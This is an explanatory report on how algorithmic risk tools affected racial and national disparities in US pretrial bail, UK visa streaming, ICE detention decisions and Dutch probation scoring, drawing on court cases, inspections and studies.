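The first step is to estimate how many people in each group would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Suppose the misconduct rate among released black defendants is 29% for judges who release 70% of them, 31% for those who release 80% and 33% for those who release 90%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 35%. Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so judges see similar defendants, and the differences in misconduct rates reflect whom they release. The researchers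 do the same for white defendants. The estimate is more reliable when the line doesn't have to extend far, so the method works best when some judges release nearly everyone.

The second step uses these averages to work out release rates. In this invented example, a judge sees 1,000 defendants from each group, and the estimated misconduct risk is 35% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants:

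| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 780 |
| Released, then misconduct | 200 | 190 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 350 | 300 |
| Release rate among these | 57% | 63% |
| Released, no misconduct | 500 | 590 |
| Would not commit misconduct | 650 | 700 |
| Release rate among these | 77% | 84% |

The raw gap in release rates is 8 points. Among people with the same misconduct potential, it is 6 or 7 points, so the difference in average risk explains only a small part of the raw gap.

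Arnold and colleagues studied nearly 600,000 real New York City cases, in which the release rates of white and black defendants differed by nearly 7 percentage points. They found that about two-thirds of this gap, or about 4 points, came from judges treating people with the same misconduct potential differently. They call this disparate impact whether it comes from prejudice, generalisations about a group or a neutral-looking rule.

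Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the same method to an algorithm in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They tested a machine-learning model that had no data on race, and it recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A simpler regression model had a similar gap. Taken at face value, this gap is larger than the judges', so replacing them with an ordinary model could have worsened this kind of disparity.

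However, comparing people who go on to behave the same way means comparing error rates, so readers who accept Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument for a single threshold will not see every gap in those rates as discrimination. The measure also relies partly on arrests, so label bias could hide some discrimination.

An algorithm discriminates by this measure when its inputs, such as prior arrests, differ systematically between black and white people with the same misconduct potential. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating these differences and removing them from the inputs. In the New York data, this eliminated the gap and made the predictions more accurate. Accuracy improved because the method corrects for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, so removing discrimination could still reduce accuracy in other settings.

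All of these New York estimates describe algorithms whose recommendations judges would always follow. In Utah and Kentucky, judges often did not.

### Whether racial gaps have changed

Most field studies suggest that risk scores have left racial gaps roughly unchanged. The clearest sign that gaps widened comes from Kentucky, at least for the state as a whole, and none of these studies convincingly shows that they narrowed.

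Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, switched to the PSA from another tool in 2014 and changed its bail policies at the same time. Afterwards, the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The second report in that series, by Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), found no effect on racial disparities in release conditions. But this evaluation compared two tools, as Kentucky's did in part, so it can't show what would happen in a court with no score. Only the trials in Wisconsin and Utah come close to showing that.

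A review brief from UMass Chan Medical School also discusses studies that found no impact on existing disparities. It suggests that one likely reason is that judges don't receive or use the scores. If so, the result is only mildly reassuring, because a biased score might do more harm if judges used it. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) defends the tools against the fear that they increase detention and racial disparities. The field evidence mostly supports this defense on disparities, but it gives little support to reformers who hoped that scores would make bail fairer.

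If a court releases 5 more people in every 100 from each racial group, many black defendants avoid jail even though the gap between groups stays the same. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm*, a study of more than 175,000 New York defendants, found that ordinary decision-making often jails people unnecessarily, but that disparities can persist even when courts use a tool that passes tests for bias.

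New York City rebuilt its pretrial release assessment using more than 1.6 million cases, and reducing racial disparities was one of three official goals, according to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment*. But by the time the new version was ready, judges had got used to holding hearings by video without any assessment, the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice reports in *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*.

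Officials in many other places could not tell whether a score had changed anything. When Mapping Pretrial Injustice interviewed officials in jurisdictions that use these tools, none could point to a reduction in racial disparities caused by the tool, and many had no figures on the race of people in their jails.

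## What lawsuits and information requests revealed about British visas and American immigration detention

American court records let researchers compare defendants' risk scores with their later behavior, but immigration agencies have been less open. Much of what the public knows about a British tool for sorting visa applications and an American tool for deciding whom to detain came from lawsuits and freedom of information requests. Because officials wrote the tools' rules down, this evidence shows what the rules were more clearly than how many people lost out because of them.

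### Red, amber and green visa applications

For years, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with software called the streaming tool. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) gives the fullest account. The tool rated each application red, amber or green to indicate how much scrutiny caseworkers should apply. Caseworkers were expected to spend more time on red applications and had to justify any approval to a more senior officer. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

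The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and applicants who held one of them automatically got a red rating. For everyone else, nationality could still combine with other factors to produce an amber or red rating. The Home Office confirmed in a letter that nationality was a factor, but did not reveal the weights.

If two engineers with the same salary and travel history apply to attend the same conference, and only one has a listed nationality, that engineer starts with a red rating whatever else is in the application. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* reports that some academic and nonprofit organisations had stopped trying to bring in colleagues from certain countries. This is one side's account, since Foxglove is a legal non-profit that worked on the case against the tool. Foxglove also says the tool processed every visa application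 to the UK, whereas the barristers on the same side refer only to "a range of applications".

### How refusals could keep a country on the list

A nationality could get onto the list if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included overstaying, working without permission and being refused a visa. Critics mainly objected that counting refusals created a feedback loop.

In an invented example, a nationality goes on the list if it has more than 10 adverse events per 100 applications. Applicants from countries X and Y are equally suitable, and under ordinary scrutiny caseworkers refuse 8 in 100 from each. One year, X also has 4 overstays per 100 applications, which brings its total to 12 and puts it on the list. All its applicants now get red ratings, and the heavier scrutiny raises refusals to 20 in 100. The next year nobody from X overstays, but the refusals alone keep X well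 above the threshold, while Y stays at 8.

This can happen even when the refusals are correct. Closer checks might uncover real problems, such as a forged bank statement, but caseworkers would also find more of them among Y's applicants if they checked those applicants as closely. Police patrols distort crime records in the same way.

The feedback loop requires that refusals count as adverse events, which they did under the ministerial authorisation that set out the rules for the list. It also requires that red ratings cause some refusals that would not otherwise have happened, which is an inference. Foxglove pointed to the gap in success rates between red and green applications, but a tool that sorted applications perfectly would also produce a large gap, because it would rate the weak ones red.

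Two other facts are more persuasive, and make it likely that red ratings caused some refusals, though neither indicates how many. Approving a red application took more work than refusing it, because caseworkers had to justify an approval, but not a refusal, to a senior officer. That could push even an unprejudiced caseworker towards refusal. In 2017 the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an official watchdog, also reported that the streaming tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". A better test would compare success rates for a single nationality just before and just after it joined the list.

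As UK Human Rights Blog describes it, the tool applies a list of nationalities, each listed because of its record. The blog compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself according to its results, but this mechanism is simpler.

### A legal challenge without a judgment

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, asked the High Court to declare the tool unlawful. Its barristers set out the case in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). JCWI's main claim was direct race discrimination under sections 13 and 29 of the Equality Act 2010, which treats nationality as part of race.

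Under British law, a public body can defend indirect discrimination by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That defence does not cover direct race discrimination, so the government needed a specific exception. The Act provides one by letting ministers authorise a "more rigorous examination" of applicants of particular nationalities.

The dispute was therefore more about how the rating was used than whether nationality counted. The authorisation arguably covered using it only to decide where caseworkers spent their time, but if it influenced who got a visa, the Home Office had gone further than ministers had allowed. JCWI also argued that the loop was irrational, since the tool could treat applications as high-risk merely because it had done so before. Foxglove added that the Home Office had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment.

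On 3 August 2020, before any hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. The BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions* reports that Foxglove called the system "speedy boarding for white people", a description the Home Office did not accept. The Home Office also said that it had already been reviewing how the tool worked.

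The suspension took effect on 7 August. The Home Office promised a new system for the end of October. Until it was ready, officials would sort applications using information about the individual, such as previous travel, and ignore nationality. The Home Office also promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection, and to disclose the results.

Monckton Chambers describes this as the first known successful legal challenge to an algorithmic decision-making system. The challenge got rid of the tool, but no court decided whether the tool was unlawful or tested the government's denial or the claimants' account of the loop. A future government that wanted to score applicants by nationality would face the same arguments, but there would be no precedent on whether such a tool is lawful.

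### British tools since 2020

The Home Office now uses or is testing a wider range of software. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October report from the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, draws on interviews, existing research and Home Office documents obtained through information requests. It describes a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which helps officials prioritise and assess cases, and another that flags possible sham marriages with a red or green light. Other software summarises asylum interviews or searches the phones of people who entered the country irregularly.

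There is good evidence that these tools exist, although the catalogue includes trials as well as systems in regular use. The claim that they discriminate is more of an inference. Chiusi argues that they rely on technologies "renowned for bias", which is a reason to test them, but testing IPIC would require data on its recommendations and the final decisions, broken down by nationality or ethnicity.

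The marriage tool could have a selective labels problem if its developers used the results of past investigations, because officials can discover a sham marriage only if they investigate the couple. If officials mostly investigated couples of certain nationalities, the records would make those nationalities look riskier.

On 18 August 2025, the campaign group Privacy International complained to Britain's data protection regulator about IPIC and a tool for reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group says that migrants "appear to be" subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that they learn too little about the tools to challenge them. The cautious wording is appropriate because Privacy International itself classifies both as "automated recommendation-making tools", which implies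 that an official still formally decides. As with the streaming tool, the practical question is whether officials ever reject the software's recommendations.

Successive British governments, including the current Labour one, have committed to using AI throughout immigration and border control. According to Chiusi, officials routinely cite national security when they refuse information requests or black out parts of documents, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the critics' claims or the government's.

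Chiusi's claim that the tools operate in a "regulatory vacuum" seems overstated, because JCWI used the Equality Act against the streaming tool and Privacy International is relying on data protection law. But both groups had to find out about the tools first, so Chiusi's proposal for a robust public register of government AI tools would address a real obstacle.

### How the American tool scores people

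US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport, and within 48 hours it initially decides whether to detain them. Congress requires detention for some, including people with certain criminal convictions. For others, ICE can choose between detention, release on a bond of at least $1,500 and release under conditions. To be released, the person has to satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will turn up for their hearings.

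In 2013 ICE began using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) nationwide to advise on these decisions. It was supposed to reduce detention. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) describes how the RCA works. Robert Koulish, a political scientist, and Kate Evans, who runs a law school clinic for immigrants, made five information requests with three colleagues. In 2016 Koulish, Evans and one of those colleagues sued the government, and a settlement gave them the scoring rules, training materials and internal memos.

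The program works through four sets of questions:

1. Does the person have a "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy, a serious illness or a history of torture?
2. Does the law require detention?
3. How dangerous is the person? The answer depends on the number, severity and recency of past offences, which come largely from an FBI database.
4. How likely is the person to abscond? Originally this depended on things like length of residence, family, a stable address, work authorisation and having a lawyer.

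Points from the last two sets produce a low, medium or high rating for danger and another for flight risk. A table then turns each pair of ratings into a recommendation, which could originally be release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

Koulish and Evans found that most people rated a high flight risk got the rating automatically because they were in a fast-track deportation process. This included even asylum seekers with family in the country and good reasons to attend their hearings.

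Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, report that ICE also judged whether the tool worked by how often staff overrode it. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 people, 95 of whom would attend all their hearings, and supervisors detain 60 of the 100 at random. The tool was wrong about 5 people if judged by attendance, but about 60 if judged by overrides, and the obvious way to improve its score on overrides is to recommend release less often.

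### How bond and release disappeared

ICE could make the RCA stricter by changing the points for a factor, the severity assigned to an offence, the cut-offs between ratings, or the recommendation for a given pair of ratings. Koulish and Evans found that it made all four kinds of change over the years.

The first big change to the tool came under President Obama in February 2015, soon after he announced that enforcement would focus on "felons, not families". The date of entry became the main factor in flight risk. Someone who had entered illegally after 1 January 2014 could no longer get a recommendation for release, even with a permanent address and relatives nearby. Drug possession now led to a medium danger rating instead of a low one. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone and recommended release only for people with low ratings for both danger and flight risk.

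In June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the release recommendation too. From then on, the RCA could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor.

Koulish and Evans argue that officers' overrides drove this second change. In the New York area, overrides for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then fell quickly once the new version arrived. Their argument is plausible given how ICE assessed the tool. But the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that the new administration wanted more detention and both the officers' decisions and the software changed as a result. In February, the Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike.

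### Low-risk people in New York

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained records of ICE's New York decisions through a lawsuit. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed the data for a later lawsuit. The judge reproduced his figures in *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020), and the table adds percentages for all cases. "Low-risk" means the RCA rated the person low for both danger and flight risk.

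| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13,532 | 6,901 |
| Released or offered bond | 29% | 1.6% |
| Low-risk cases | 874 | 322 |
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Low-risk, released or offered bond | 47% | 4% |

The 47% and 4% figures both include people who were offered bond and may not have been able to pay it, although the fall between them is often described as a fall in releases. The NYCLU has also given the later figure as 3%, which seems to leave out the three people offered bond.

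The drop began before June 2017. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE detained 35% of low-risk people without bond in 2014, about two-thirds after the February 2015 changes, and between 80% and 100% from 2017. The 47% is therefore an average of a fairly lenient period and a much stricter one, and two administrations share responsibility for the decline.

After 2015 it was also harder to be rated "low-risk", meaning low for both danger and flight risk. ICE was still far less willing to release the people who met these stricter criteria. If the criteria had stayed the same, the fall in releases might have looked even steeper.

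Koulish and Evans also say that the share of low-risk people among those detained without bond in New York doubled from about 15% to more than 30% after Trump took office. This is probably a mistake, because their table gives nearly the same percentages for people with a low danger rating, whatever their flight risk. In the figures before the court, only about 5% of cases after June 2017 were rated low for both danger and flight risk. The figure for all cases may be more important, since the fall from 29% to 1.6% affected far more people.

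### The *Velesaca* ruling

In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, sued ICE on behalf of people its New York office had detained without bond, alleging that the office had an unannounced "no-release policy".

One claimant, Abraham Uzategui, was a Peruvian delivery worker who had overstayed a visitor's visa. The police had charged him with petty theft. ICE arrested him on 18 February, and he first saw an immigration judge on 3 March. The judge gave him until 9 April to prepare a bond application with a lawyer. People in his position spend weeks in jail before they can challenge their detention. According to the complaint, about 40% of detainees got bond once they had a proper hearing.

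ICE denied having a no-release policy and did not argue that one would be legal. William Joyce, the deputy director of the New York office, said that officers considered each case individually. He said that most people stayed in detention because 2,108 of the 2,477 people arrested in the 2019 financial year had a conviction or pending charges, and because more people nationwide were missing their hearings.

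Judge Alvin Hellerstein was not persuaded. These facts might explain a high detention rate, but they could explain a sudden rise only if they had changed around 2017, and ICE did not claim that they had. Other figures in the case showed that arrests of people without a criminal background had increased. ICE also argued that the tool was passing more decisions to supervisors, but Hellerstein replied that this would not explain the steep rise in detention, whoever made the decisions.

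The judge ruled on 31 March 2020 that the claimants would probably be able to prove the policy existed, and ordered ICE's New York office not to be stricter than it had been before 6 June 2017. His written opinion followed in May. ICE asked him to modify the order, and he refused. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the agency then appealed but withdrew the appeal in October.

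The ruling was preliminary, and its legal basis was fairly narrow. ICE's own regulations require it to assess people individually, and an agency has to follow its regulations and explain changes of policy. The judge did not find that the RCA discriminated by race or nationality. The claimants argued that ICE was ignoring disabilities, but the judge rejected that claim because they had no data to support it.

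The case also lends some support to Chugh (2022), who disagrees with much of the scholarship on the RCA and argues that risk assessment tools can strengthen detainees' rights to a fair process. Without the tool's ratings, ICE could more easily have said that the people it arrested after 2017 were more dangerous. But its own software had rated 322 of them low-risk, and ICE had released or offered bond to only 12.

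### What officers did when the advice changed

The New York figures cover several years in which arrests, priorities and the tool all changed. To isolate the effect of the June 2017 update, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after it. People arrested in late May and in mid-June should be much alike, so a sudden jump between the two groups is probably due to the new software rather than a gradual shift in attitudes. Hausman had worked for the claimants in *Velesaca*, but a researcher's sympathies have less room to affect the results with this method than with a simple comparison of two periods.

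He found that the share of decisions in which ICE released people or offered them bond fell by about half, from around 10% to around 5%. The same update made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and it began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Before the update, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Even so, a release recommendation seems to have been almost necessary for release. After the update removed release recommendations, officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers who did choose release.

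If two people had identical histories, with a clean record and a settled home, the tool could recommend release for the one arrested on 1 June and not for the one arrested on 8 June, even though the officer knew exactly as much about both. Officers who treated the recommendation as evidence of risk should have given detention advice less weight once the tool recommended detention for almost everyone, but they barely adjusted.

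Judges are more willing than ICE officers to reject advice to lock someone up. In the Virginia study by Stevenson and Doleac, as Hausman summarises it, judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27% of recommendations against it. Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers almost never override advice to detain. He suggests that the reason may be a lack of independence, since ICE officers answer to supervisors and judges do not. Paperwork is a less likely explanation, because officers had to give reasons for disagreeing with the tool in either direction and often did so when it recommended release.

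ICE changed the flight-risk scoring and the recommendations at the same time, so Hausman cannot say how much each contributed to the increase in detention. His data also contain no information on race or nationality, so he cannot tell whether the software update affected some groups more than others.

### A loop in one tool, a decision in the other

Officials wrote the rules for both tools, which caused harm without a statistical model trained on skewed data. But the rules became harsher in different ways, and the remedies also differ.

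The British list of nationalities drew on past enforcement, so the Home Office's own refusals could keep a nationality on it for another year without anyone deciding that it should stay. The officials running the list may well have believed that it reflected real risk. Excluding refusals from the count would break this loop, but it would not settle whether a rule that automatically rates certain nationalities red is acceptable.

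ICE deliberately removed the release recommendation from its tool. It did not base that decision on records of who misses hearings, so better records would not have brought the recommendation back. Hausman concludes that changes like this should be public, as other policy changes are. If Koulish and Evans are right that ICE adjusted the RCA to reduce overrides, then the agency's past behaviour influenced its tool, as happened in Britain, although somebody at ICE still had to approve each new version.

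A tool deliberately changed in this way can also pass some common fairness tests. A tool that recommends detention for everybody has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero in every racial group, and it flags the same share of each group. Comparing versions of the scoring rules would reveal the change.

### What the court orders changed

ICE kept using the 2017 version in New York after the injunction. In NYCLU (2020), a motion to enforce the injunction, the claimants reported that an ICE witness could not name any substantive policy the agency had changed to comply. They also said the 2017 version classified significantly more people as risks.

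The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every case covered, train its officers, record its reasoning on a worksheet, and not adopt a blanket no-release policy. But the settlement did not require any particular outcome, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

Between the settlement and February 2025, ICE's New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, according to Newsday. That is slightly less than in the period that led to the lawsuit. Biden was president for most of the time after the settlement that these figures cover. The mix of people arrested may have changed, so the two periods are not strictly comparable. Still, the figures suggest that the software was not the only thing keeping people in detention, and that officers can fill in a form about each person and reach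 the same answer almost every time. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that ICE was violating the settlement, ordered it to draw up a compliance plan with the claimants' lawyers, and extended the monitoring.

It is unclear whether ICE still uses the RCA. ICE offices nationwide were using it in March 2022, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). The tool has become less relevant since mid-2025, when the Trump administration declared that anyone who had entered the country without inspection must stay in detention without access to bond, however long they had lived there. A federal appeals court in New York rejected this reading of the law in April 2026, according to NYCLU's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Against Trump Administration’s New Mandatory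 Detention Policy*.

The Supreme Court agreed in October to decide the matter, which affects tens of thousands of people, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* (2026). If the government wins, ICE will not be able to release these people on bond, even if their risk scores are low.

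## What inspections found in Dutch probation and visa systems

Outsiders needed lawsuits and information requests to learn how the British and American immigration tools worked. In the Netherlands, government inspectors have read the source code of a probation tool, and the foreign ministry has paid a company to test its visa software for bias. These inquiries examined the tools more closely, but neither measured whether people who pose the same risk get different treatment because of their origin.

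### A Swedish formula for Dutch suspects

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example by recommending treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. In 2018 the probation service adopted OxRec, a tool from the University of Oxford that estimates someone's chance of reoffending within one or two years. Officers had to fill it in for every case, about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) concluded in its February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), that the service had not used OxRec responsibly.

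The developers derived OxRec's weights from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the rate of reoffending. A weight of w multiplies that rate by e^w. For violent reoffending, drug misuse has a weight of 0.4117, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Being a woman has a weight of −1.364, so the estimated rate for women is about a quarter of the rate for otherwise identical men. The software adds up a person's weights and converts the total into a percentage and a category. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high.

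The Dutch caseload differs in that it includes convicted people who are not in prison and suspects whom no court has convicted. Before adopting OxRec, the probation service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks reoffenders above other people, was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The inspectors call the Dutch result "limited", but it is similar to the results for the American pretrial tools.

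OxRec also greatly overestimated the risk in the Dutch sample, so the developers multiplied everyone's prediction by the same factor. This corrects the average but keeps the Swedish weights. Suppose a tool predicts a 40% risk for two equally large groups, and 25% of one and 35% of the other reoffend. Multiplying every prediction by 0.75 gives 30% for both groups, which is right on average but too high for the first group and too low for the second.

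The answers also changed meaning, because Dutch definitions differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 characteristics in the tool. In Sweden, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, volunteering and looking after one's children count too. A full-time parent with no paid work therefore gets the weight for employed people, although such parents counted as unemployed in the Swedish data. The developers think the new definitions may partly explain the lower AUC.

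### A migration background for everyone

The original OxRec had two further inputs, a migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis, and both raised the score. The Dutch version omits both. The probation service left out migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination, and the Dutch test data contained no information on severe mental illness.

The software instead gives every person 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. If the full weight were 0.4, everyone would get 0.123, wherever they or their parents came from. The software also scores everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, so it underestimates the risk of people who have one.

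The inspectors object that developers normally use such averages to study whole populations, and that the averages produce errors for individuals. They say the service should have retrained the model without the missing inputs, re-estimating all its weights. This is good advice for the mental illness input, but removing migration background this way could make indirect discrimination worse.

Suppose that 40% of people with a migration background and 30% of other people have a recorded new offence, whatever neighbourhood they live in. Half the residents of district P have a migration background, compared with one in ten in district Q. A model trained with background as an input will give neighbourhood no weight, because neighbourhood makes no difference once background is accounted for. If the developers then assign everyone the average background, residents of both districts get the same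 score of about 33%. If they instead retrain the model without background, it will score residents of P 4 percentage points higher, because 35% of people in P have a recorded new offence and 31% in Q do. Neighbourhood is then a proxy for migration background, and it also raises the scores of P's residents who have no migration background.

The service could avoid this by retraining the model on Dutch data that include people's origins, then using the average value for origin when scoring each person. It would have to collect data on origin even though the tool would not use them to tell people apart.

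### Swapped formulas

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid also found three faults in the probation service's software, all of which had been there since 2018:

- OxRec has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the programmers had swapped them. The tool therefore overestimated the risk of people who were not in prison and underestimated the risk of prisoners.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. Because of the swap, these people happened to get the right formula.
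- For general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571. Drug misuse thus raised the estimated rate by 67% when it should have raised it by 77%.

Neither skewed data nor a deliberate policy caused these mistakes, but they could still have affected ethnic groups unequally. For instance, if suspects from one group more often await trial at home, a larger share of them will have had inflated scores. The inspectors did not look into this.

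The test that produced the AUC of 0.68 used the published formula, not the faulty software. The service never repeated the test, so nobody knows how well the version that officers used predicted reoffending.

### What the 21% measures

To estimate the effect of the faults, the inspectors ran a simulation covering all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. They calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did it.

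| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of the combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. When it overestimated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

In its press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid said that the faults led to a wrong risk estimate in about a quarter of recommendations. The simulation doesn't support this claim, because it contains combinations of answers and no actual people. The appendix on methods describes no weighting by how common each combination is, so a combination that fits nobody in the country counts as much as one that fits thousands of people.

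This could even reverse the result. The form has four options for time in detention, and three of them are six months or longer. If the simulation used all four equally often, three-quarters of its cases were people with long detentions, whose risk scores the swap lowered. That would largely explain why 75% of the errors were underestimates. If most people in the real caseload have spent little or no time in detention, OxRec may have rated more people too high than too low.

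The benchmark is also questionable. "Correct" here means that the result agrees with the developers' original design, which counts a migration background as extra risk. If the Dutch version scored someone with a migration background the same as anyone else, the simulation could record an underestimate, even though a higher score would have been discriminatory. The question about severe mental illness distorts the result further. It has a yes-or-no answer, so presumably half of the combinations describe someone who is severely ill, which must be far more than in reality.

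The faults were serious, but the figures of 14.4% and 6.7% give little indication of how many people the faults affected. The probation service could find out by applying the right formula to the answers it has stored since 2018.

### Neighbourhood and income

OxRec still uses a neighbourhood score and a person's income. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that the tool does not ask about ethnicity, and the minister said the tool selects people by socioeconomic status, not origin. Neither explained why neighbourhood could not be a proxy for ethnicity.

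The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights lists both variables as likely proxies for race or nationality. Its standards allow an agency to use them only under strict conditions, such as that they make the tool substantially better and that there is no reasonable alternative. The inspectors found that the service had not shown that it met any of these conditions, and had not compared OxRec's accuracy with and without the two variables. They therefore consider the tool's current use unlawful.

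The service had argued that the neighbourhood score has "minimal impact", changing the predicted risk by 0 to 2 percentage points on average. If so, the score can hardly make the predictions substantially better, which weakens the case for using it. Two points can still matter to someone near a cut-off, since a risk of 29% is low and a risk of 31% is medium.

The inspectors did not measure whether scores or errors differed between ethnic groups, and the service had never done so. They found that the service used two suspect variables without justifying them, but did not show that people with a migration background got worse advice. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government accepts that the variables may lead to indirect discrimination but says that their use could be justified under strict conditions. To test for differences between groups, researchers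 would have to link scores and later offences to data on people's origins. Even then, they would be relying on recorded offences, which depend on policing.

### How probation officers used the score

Officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons. Their final judgment matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. An officer and a formula that use the same criminal record will often agree anyway, so this figure doesn't show how much officers relied on OxRec.

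Other evidence also suggests that the score influenced officers' judgments. Officers saw the OxRec result immediately before entering their own judgment, which could anchor them to it. A training podcast told officers that their judgment without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. For cases where OxRec gave a low risk and the officer thought it was medium, the podcast suggested checking whether the score was only a point or two below the next category. In interviews with five officers, the inspectors heard that OxRec counted as much as the officers' own assessment and sometimes settled doubtful cases, although some said they could certainly disagree with it. The inspectors also cite a Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam study, which found that OxRec and criminal history had the most influence on the final judgment, and that OxRec was the most important factor when officers judged the risk of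 violent reoffending.

The scores also reached the courts. The inspectors found 97 published rulings that mention OxRec, and courts publish only some of their rulings.

For men accused or convicted of sexual offences, officers also use STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. The inspectors found no coding faults in these tools and saw less risk of discrimination, but they noticed a problem with the labels. A "high" risk starts at 19.6% on the STATIC-99R, compared with 50% for general reoffending and 30% for violence on OxRec. Officers see no percentages for the STATIC-99R, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same on both.

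### The suspension

In July 2025, the inspectors told the probation service about the faults. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Since then, officers have relied on a structured questionnaire, with checks by colleagues. The service intends to bring back an improved OxRec and has promised to look into possible discrimination first.

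The government gave parliament more details in March, in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). Asked how many violent offenders had gone free early because of the faults, the state secretary replied that nobody can reconstruct whether officers would have given different advice without them, because the advice always rested on human judgment. The scores themselves can be recalculated, though the state secretary did not mention this. The government expected to report on progress in the autumn of 2026.

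People with identical answers got different scores before and after the formulas were repaired, so researchers could check whether officers' judgments shifted too. Hausman used the same approach to study the American detention tool.

It is disputed whether a formula this simple falls under the EU's AI Act. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, examines this question using OxRec as an example.

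### How the foreign ministry sorts visa applicants

The probation service removed migration background from its tool, but the Dutch foreign ministry openly uses nationality to sort short-stay visa applications. According to *Ethnic Profiling*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with the newspaper NRC, the ministry has profiled millions of applicants since 2015 using variables such as nationality, sex and age. One risk profile covered Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, and another covered unmarried Nepalese men of about 35 to 40 who wanted a tourist visa.

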